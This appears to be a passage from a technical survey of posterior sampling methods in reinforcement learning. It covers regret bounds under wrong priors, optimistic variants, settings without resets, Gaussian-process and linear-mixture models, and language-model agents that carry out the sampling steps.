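The environment's rewards matter only through what they reveal about the best policy. PIPS stops when a long series of posterior draws contains no challenger. It multiplies all the counts by a factor η below 1 to widen the posterior, which makes the series much shorter. For an error probability of δ, the length grows roughly as (1/δ)^η, so with δ = 10⁻⁶ the main factor is about 30 at η = 0.25, compared with a million at η = 1.

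When the optimal policy is unique, the average number of episodes matches the lower bound as δ goes to zero. For moderate δ there is no comparable guarantee, and the result doesn't show how the number depends on S, A and H. In experiments, PIPS improved most over PSRL and an optimistic method in an MDP where the optimal first action rarely reaches certain states. The agent has to take an inferior first action to learn what to do in those states, and a method that minimises regret avoids that action.

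### Learning every row equally well

The goal can also be to estimate the model itself, for instance if several later tasks will use it. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) aims to minimize the largest error over all rows. Its agent ignores the environment's rewards and instead rewards each state-action pair with the sum of the posterior variances of the entries in its row, raised to a power κ. It then plans in the posterior-mean MDP, without sampling, under the constraint that every pair receives some minimum share of the visits.

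The power κ controls how strongly the agent concentrates on the least certain rows. The traveller's unknown road at belief (1, 1) has a total variance of 0.167, and the row with parameters (13/3, 4/3, 1/3) has 0.061. The road's reward is 2.7 times as large as the other row's with κ = 1, and about 150 times as large with κ = 5.

Gu and colleagues prove that, for long enough runs, the largest variance is within a factor of what the best possible division of visits would give, and that this factor approaches 1 as κ grows. In practice, a very large κ is not always best, because the agent goes straight to the worst rows and neglects others on the way. Gu and colleagues tested values from 1 to 100 on versions of three standard control problems with 100 to 400 states. With the largest number of observations, every value of κ gave a lower worst-case error than the five other exploration methods.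 Posterior sampling was not one of the five, but it would be a poor choice here because it stops visiting a row once the row no longer affects which policy is best.

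## What happens with a wrong prior, no resets or too many states?

The regret bounds for posterior sampling assume that the true MDP is drawn from the agent's prior and that the environment resets after every episode. The bounds also grow with the number of states, so they are too loose to be useful when there are millions of states. Few practical problems meet both assumptions and have a small enough state space.

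### A prior that gives the truth little weight

Osband and colleagues derive a partial guarantee for a wrong prior from the Bayesian one. Suppose that a class of MDPs has prior probability q. Regret is never negative on average, so this class cannot contribute more than the whole Bayesian regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Regret}\mid M\in\text{class}\big]\le\frac{\text{Bayesian regret}}{q}.$$

Dividing by a constant does not change how the bound grows with T, so they conclude that the regret still grows roughly as √T as long as the prior gives the true MDP nonzero probability.

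That conclusion is too optimistic for a continuous prior, such as a Dirichlet prior, which gives every single MDP probability zero. The inequality then covers only the average over a class of MDPs around the true one, and the agent could still do badly in some of them. The factor 1/q can also be very large. RiverSwim has 12 rows. If the prior gives each row an independent 5% chance of being close to the true one, the class of MDPs close to the true one has probability 0.05¹², which multiplies the bound by about 4 × 10¹⁵. Even with q = 1/1000, a bound of the form b√T/q falls below T, the largest possible regret, only after b²/q² steps, a million times as many as with q = 1.

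A problem with two candidate models shows how much of this pessimism is justified. Suppose the traveller knows that the unknown road leads to the good town with probability either 0.55 + Δ or 0.55 − Δ. The higher number is the true one, and she gives it prior probability q. She takes the unknown road only when she draws the higher number, which happens about once in 1/q journeys while her belief stays near q. She needs on the order of 1/Δ² trips on that road to tell the two numbers apart, which takes about 1/(qΔ²) journeys, and she loses Δ on most of them. The worst case for T journeys is a Δ of about 1/√(qT). She then makes all T journeys before she learns which number is true, and her regret is about TΔ = √(T/q).

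Che-Yu Liu and Lihong Li proved in 2015 that, for two actions and two models, √(T/q) is also an upper bound on the regret of posterior sampling, up to a constant. Over 10,000 journeys, √(T/q) is 141 for q = 1/2 and 1,000 for q = 0.01. They also proved that a good prior helps. When q is close to 1, the regret is at most of order √((1−q)T), which is 10 for q = 0.99 over the same number of journeys.

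The factor is 1/√q here instead of 1/q because the data raise the traveller's belief in the true model on average. With q = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, a good trip raises that belief to 1.44% and a bad one lowers it to 0.64%. The average is 1.16%, since good trips are more common than she expects. In general, the average belief in the true model never falls below its starting value, so she never stops trying the unknown road. If q is zero, no data can raise her belief, as with the traveller who ruled out every p above 0.5.

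### Drawing several samples and keeping the best

A guarantee that holds for every MDP needs a different proof from the Bayesian one, which relies on the sampled and true MDPs having the same optimal value on average. If the true MDP is fixed and the prior does not describe it, the sampled values may be too low in episode after episode. Optimistic algorithms avoid this because their values are almost never too low. Posterior sampling can avoid it too if the agent draws several candidate transition rows for each state-action pair and plans with the one that has the highest expected next value.

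Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, analysed an algorithm of this kind without resets. For each state-action pair, it draws a number of transition rows proportional to S, up to a logarithmic factor, and treats each row as a separate action in an enlarged MDP. It also widens the posterior by dividing the Dirichlet parameters by a constant κ. They claimed a regret of order D√(SAT), where the diameter D is the largest average number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the best route. This would have improved on UCRL2's bound by a factor of √S, but the proof contained a mistake. Agrawal and Jia (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, give a corrected bound of order DS√(AT), which matches UCRL2's. It holds with high probability in every MDP with a finite diameter, provided that T is large enough.

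The bound says little about how well the algorithm would do in practice. It uses the posterior only for pairs with more than

$$\sqrt{TS/A}+12\,\omega S^4$$

visits, where ω is 720 times a logarithm. For 10 states, 5 actions and two million steps, this threshold is about 1.9 billion visits. The agent would never reach it and would rely on a simpler rule throughout, which lowers the observed frequencies a little and gives the spare probability to one state picked at random. Agrawal and Jia made no attempt to optimise the constants, and they are not sure that the extra samples do more than make the proof work.

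The remaining gap to the lower bound closed with OPSRL, which Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, designed for episodic problems whose rules may differ from step to step. OPSRL changes PSRL in three ways:

- It adds an imaginary state with a reward of 2 per step, where real rewards are at most 1. The prior consists of imagined transitions to this state, so an untried action looks better than any real one.
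- It divides all counts by a constant κ before drawing, which widens the posterior.
- It draws J rows for every state, action and step, and backward induction uses the best of them.

The formula for J corresponds to a chance of at least 8% that a single draw is high enough. With J draws, the chance that all of them are too low is at most 0.92^J, so J only needs to grow logarithmically with the problem's size. In the running example with 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, about 270 draws per row are enough to keep the failure probability at 5%.

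With known rewards, OPSRL's regret in every MDP is, with high probability, at most of order √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, ignoring logarithms. The first term matches the lower bound. However, κ is about 111 in the example, which makes the draws roughly ten times as spread out as the true posterior. The theorem also requires well over a thousand imagined transitions per row, while the agent visits each row only 2,000 times on average. An agent with these settings would explore far more than PSRL, so it would be protected in every MDP but learn more slowly in those that the prior describes well.

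### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate its prior from the earlier ones. Suppose the traveller has crossed many valleys and the unknown road was good about 70% of the time. Starting the next valley with the belief (7, 3) instead of (1, 1) raises the probability that posterior sampling takes the unknown road on the first journey from 0.45 to 0.85.

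Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, study this idea for tasks whose optimal action values are weighted sums of known features. Each task's weights come from the same normal distribution, which the agent does not know. The agent samples weights instead of a whole MDP and takes the action with the highest value under them. It uses a vague prior in the first tasks. After that, it estimates the weights of every finished task by least squares and uses their average as the prior mean for the next task. A second version also estimates the covariance, which describes how much tasks differ, and then enlarges it. If the estimated covariance were too small, the agent would be too sure that the current task is like the average one to notice that it differs.

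They measure the extra regret compared with an agent that knows the true prior. For n tasks of K episodes each, it is of order

$$H^4S^{3/2}\sqrt{AKn}$$

if the covariance is known, and K times as large if the agent has to learn it. Both bounds grow as √n, so the extra regret per task shrinks as tasks accumulate. But they beat the bound for an agent that ignores earlier tasks only after about H² tasks in the first case and K²H² in the second. With 20 steps and 100 episodes per task, that is 400 tasks or four million.

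In simulations of a recommendation service, after a short period of exploration, both versions performed nearly as well as the agent that knows the prior, even when the features or the prior were wrong. The theory therefore seems to overstate the difficulty of learning the covariance. The proof that the warm-up within each task is short assumes that each state-action pair on its own gives information about all the weights. As written, this assumption cannot hold with more than one feature.

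### Learning without resets

Without episodes, the agent has to decide when to draw a new MDP. If it draws too often, it keeps changing direction, as in the corridor example, and if it draws too rarely, it follows an outdated guess for a long time. One option is to treat every H steps as an episode. Osband and colleagues note that the agent is then compared only with policies that plan at most H steps ahead, and someone has to choose H.

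Under the doubling rule from their simulations, the agent draws again whenever the visit count of some state-action pair has doubled. Each count can double only about log₂ T times, so the agent draws at most about SA log₂ T times. For 10 states, 5 actions and a million steps, that is about 1,000 draws, most of them early on. Osband and colleagues did not prove a bound for this rule.

A proof is harder than it looks because, under the doubling rule, the length of an episode depends on which MDP the agent samples. The Bayesian argument compares the average reward per step in the sampled MDP with that in the true one. The two are equal in expectation, and they stay equal if both are multiplied by a number the agent knows at the start of the episode, but the agent doesn't know the episode's length then. If the most promising samples also led to the longest episodes, the predicted rewards would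 be too high on average.

Ouyang, Gagrani and colleagues solved this in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) by adding a second stopping rule, which limits each episode to at most one step more than the previous one. The agent knows this maximum in advance, and using it in place of the true length adds at most 1 to the regret per episode. There are at most √(2SAT log T) episodes, or about 37,000 in the example with a million steps. The Bayesian regret is then of order BS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the span, the largest advantage in total reward that one starting state can have over another under the best policy. The algorithm doesn't need to know B or T.

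The constant in the theorem is 49, so with 10 states, 5 actions and B = 10, the bound falls below T only after about three billion steps. In simulations on a benchmark problem and on random MDPs, the algorithm outperformed earlier algorithms with bounds of the same order in T.

### One step into a trap

The theorem assumes that the prior contains only weakly communicating MDPs. In such an MDP, some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Independent Dirichlet rows nearly satisfy this assumption. Every sampled row has only positive probabilities, so the sampled MDP never contains a trap. But these probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero, so an escape can take arbitrarily long and no finite B holds for every draw.

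An example shows why every learner needs some assumption of this kind. A traveller stands at a fork where one road leads to a town with reward 1 at every step and the other leads to a pit with reward 0 at every step. She doesn't know which road is which, she gets no reward at the fork, and she can't return from either place. Before she leaves the fork, she observes the same thing whether the town is on the left or the right, so her probability of going left is the same in both cases. In at least one case, her chance of reaching the town is therefore at most 1/2, and her expected regret over T steps is at least (T − 1)/2. This holds for every algorithm and every prior, however large T is. If she were reset to the fork after H steps, she would learn from one mistake which road leads to the town, and she would lose at most H in reward.

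Regret proportional to T is unavoidable here, but some learners still do much better than others when traps are possible. Suppose the known road gives a reward of 0.55 per step and leads straight back to the fork. The traveller assigns the unknown road a 10% chance of leading to the town and a 90% chance of leading to the pit. Over a long run, the unknown road would give an average of only 0.1 per step, so the Bayes-optimal traveller never takes it.

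Under posterior sampling, she takes the unknown road whenever she draws the town, which happens with probability 0.1 in each episode. Journeys on the known road never change that probability. After 44 episodes, there is a 99% chance that she has taken the unknown road, and with Ouyang and colleagues' stopping rules those episodes last at most about 1,000 steps in total. Posterior sampling eventually tries everything that has a reasonable chance of being best. That is sensible when mistakes are temporary, but here she ends up in the pit nine times out of ten.

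### Replacing the table with shared parameters

A robot arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has 10¹² states. The agent will never visit most of them, let alone often enough to estimate a row, so it has to use what it learns in one state to estimate the rows of others. This requires a model in which a modest number of unknown quantities determine all the rows.

In a linear-mixture MDP, these quantities are d weights for each step, and

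$$P_h(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_{h,i}(s,a,s')\,\theta_{h,i}.$$

The agent knows the features φ but not the weights θ. In the easiest case to picture, the true probabilities are a blend of those in d complete models of the environment. Suppose a traveller has two maps of a valley that disagree, and the true probabilities put weight θ on the first map and 1 − θ on the second. The maps give success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for one road, and 0.4 and 0.8 for another. If all values of θ are equally likely at first, a successful trip on the first road raises the average of θ from 0.5 to 0.61. This lowers the traveller's estimate for the second road from 0.60 to 0.56, although she has never taken it.

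In the paper that also settled the tabular case, Goo and Hong prove that the Bayesian regret of PSRL in linear-mixture MDPs is of order d√(H³K), up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on the number of states, and it matches the lower bound for such problems. The prior may link the weights in any way, but the rewards must be known and the features and weights must be bounded. An earlier bound by Li and Luo was larger by a factor of √H and assumed that the weights for different steps were independent.

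With five weights, 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, the linear-mixture formula gives about 141,000, compared with a maximum possible regret of two million. For a million states and 10 actions, the tabular formula √(SAH³K) would give 89 million, which is above that maximum and so guarantees nothing. But the full linear-mixture bound also includes a logarithm to the fourth power, which keeps it above the maximum until K exceeds 10¹⁵ episodes, even with the constants set to 1.

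### Continuous states and Gaussian processes

Real numbers, such as positions and speeds, are a more natural way to describe the state of a physical system. The next state is f(s,a) plus normally distributed noise, where f is an unknown function. A Gaussian process is a prior over such functions. It treats the values of f at any list of points as jointly normal. A function called the kernel gives the covariance between the values at two points, which is usually high when the points are close together.

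The posterior has a closed form. Suppose f(x) has prior variance 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and the agent observes y at x. At a neighbouring point whose covariance with x is 0.8, the posterior mean becomes 0.8y/1.1 = 0.73y and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8²/1.1 = 0.42. At a distant point with covariance 0.1, the variance is still 0.99. The agent therefore learns a lot about similar situations from one observation, but almost nothing about very different ones.

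Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, prove a Bayesian regret bound for PSRL with this prior. It is of order

$$H\sqrt{(d_s+d_a)\,\gamma_T\,T\log T},$$

where $d_s$ and $d_a$ are the numbers of coordinates of a state and an action. The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the information about f that the agent's own observations provide on average. The theorem assumes that

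- each coordinate of f is an independent draw from the agent's Gaussian process,
- the reward function is known and bounded,
- the noise variance is known and the set of actions is bounded, and
- the kernel is bounded and does not change too abruptly between nearby points.

Much of the work deals with unbounded states, which earlier proofs left out or handled badly. Gaussian noise can push the state arbitrarily far from the origin, and over an unbounded region the information the agent could collect grows in proportion to T, which would make the bound useless. Flynn and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, every state the agent visits lies within a ball around the origin whose radius grows only like √((d_s + d_a) log T). If the state at one step lies in a ball, the next state is a value of f over that ball plus noise, and extreme values of a Gaussian process over a ball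 are very unlikely. They apply this argument at each step and show that the radius doesn't build up over an episode.

How fast the regret grows depends on the smoothness of f. For the Matérn family of kernels, whose parameter ν controls smoothness, the bound grows as T to the power (ν + d)/(2ν + d), with d = d_s + d_a. In a navigation task with two state and two action coordinates, this gives exponents of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.72 for ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. For the squared exponential kernel, which is very smooth, the exponent is 1/2. In simulations with 100 episodes of 20 steps, the measured growth followed these rates closely, and smoother priors gave lower regret. The test conditions favored the theory, because the true functions came from the same priors that the agent used.

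### When the draw or the plan is only approximate

These theorems all assume that the agent draws exactly from its posterior and solves the sampled MDP exactly. Neither is possible for continuous states, and Flynn and colleagues approximated both in their experiments. Even the blend of two maps has no conjugate posterior.

Imperfect planning is a smaller problem. If the agent's policy falls short of the best one in the sampled MDP by at most ε per episode, the same proof works with an extra term that adds at most Kε to the regret over K episodes. Ouyang and colleagues prove a corresponding result without resets, where the regret bound has the same order as with exact planning if the error in episode k is at most 1/(k + 1).

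An inexact draw does more damage because the proof requires the sampled and true MDPs to have the same distribution given the data. Suppose the probability the sampler gives to any set of MDPs differs from the true posterior probability by at most δ. Optimal values lie between 0 and H, so the average optimal value of the sampled MDP can differ from the true average by up to Hδ. The probability that the sampled MDP falls outside the confidence set can also rise by up to δ, and each time this happens it can add up to H to the regret. With these two errors, the 2013 proof gives the old bound plus 2HδK. With H = 20, K = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 40,000, and it grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Unless the sampler improves over time, the proof no longer guarantees that the regret per episode goes to zero.

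The direction of the error matters too. Draws that are too spread out delay learning, but OPSRL shows that an agent can widen its posterior tenfold and still have a regret bound of optimal order. Draws that are too concentrated can end exploration permanently. For example, at belief (1, 2), about 20% of the traveller's draws lie above 0.55, and a sampler that missed them would keep her on the known road forever.

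An agent can randomise its value function instead of sampling an MDP. RLSVI (randomised least-squares value iteration) works much like Gaussian PSRL from the 2017 chain experiments. The agent adds normally distributed noise to the rewards before backward induction in its estimated model, so the values of rarely tried actions are sometimes high enough that it tries them.

RLSVI carries over to value functions with few parameters, and researchers have used the same idea with neural networks. Tiapkin and colleagues review its regret bounds for tabular MDPs, which hold in every such MDP. Russo proved the first in 2019, of order H²S^{3/2}√(AK), which is S√H times the lower bound. In 2021 Xiong and colleagues removed this excess by scaling the noise to the observed variance. Tiapkin and colleagues suspect that RLSVI does worse than PSRL in experiments because a Dirichlet posterior adapts to the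 variance automatically, while added noise has to be tuned to it.

### Language models as samplers

Many tasks have states made of text, for which nobody can write down a Dirichlet or Gaussian prior. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, assign the steps of PSRL to three language models. One keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is, and revises it after each episode. A second writes one hypothesis about the environment that is consistent with the summary. The third chooses actions as if the hypothesis were true. None of the models is prompted to explore.

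The summary can take any form that suits the task. For a bandit, the prior is the phrase "Beta(1,1)" for each arm, and the first model then keeps counts. For the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a target word, since that word determines every reward and transition.

| Task | Agent with three models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Five-armed bandit, 100 rounds | Lower regret than exact Thompson sampling at the best setting | Too greedy at lower settings |
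| Lock with three different digits, 8 attempts | Better than the other language-model agents | 720 possible codes |
| Wordle, 6 attempts | Better than the other agents based on the same model | Five different letters |
| RiverSwim with 3 states | Failed with GPT-4o, matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini | Other agents usually settled for the small reward |

The bandit result depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 1 or less, the hypothesis in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes so far, which is the overconcentrated kind of error. Exploration resembled Thompson sampling only at higher temperatures, and the best result came at 1.2. The advantage over exact Thompson sampling came from 20 runs of 100 rounds, so it is weak evidence about long-run regret. Arumugam and Griffiths expect regret at the lower temperatures to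 grow in proportion to time.

A customer-service task directly tested a wrong prior. The agent had 20 turns to find the cause of a customer's problem by asking questions or suggesting solutions. When GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of likely causes with probabilities, the list sometimes left out the true cause, and PSRL has no way to recover from that. Even so, none of the other agents did significantly better. When the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, with a probability that GPT-4o chose, the PSRL agent did far better than the others.

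In the game tasks, better reasoning did not make up for a worse method of exploration. All the agents improved at Wordle when they used DeepSeek-R1, but the best of the other agents with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than the three-model agent with the weaker GPT-4o.

The language models were weakest at planning under uncertainty. In RiverSwim the sampled hypothesis is a list of transition probabilities, and the third model has to work out the best policy from it. Backward induction does this exactly in a fraction of a second. o1-mini managed it with three states but failed in a longer river. The models date from 2024, and the much stronger ones now available may not fail in this way. They would still lack a guarantee, because nobody has shown that a hypothesis written by a language model follows the posterior distribution.
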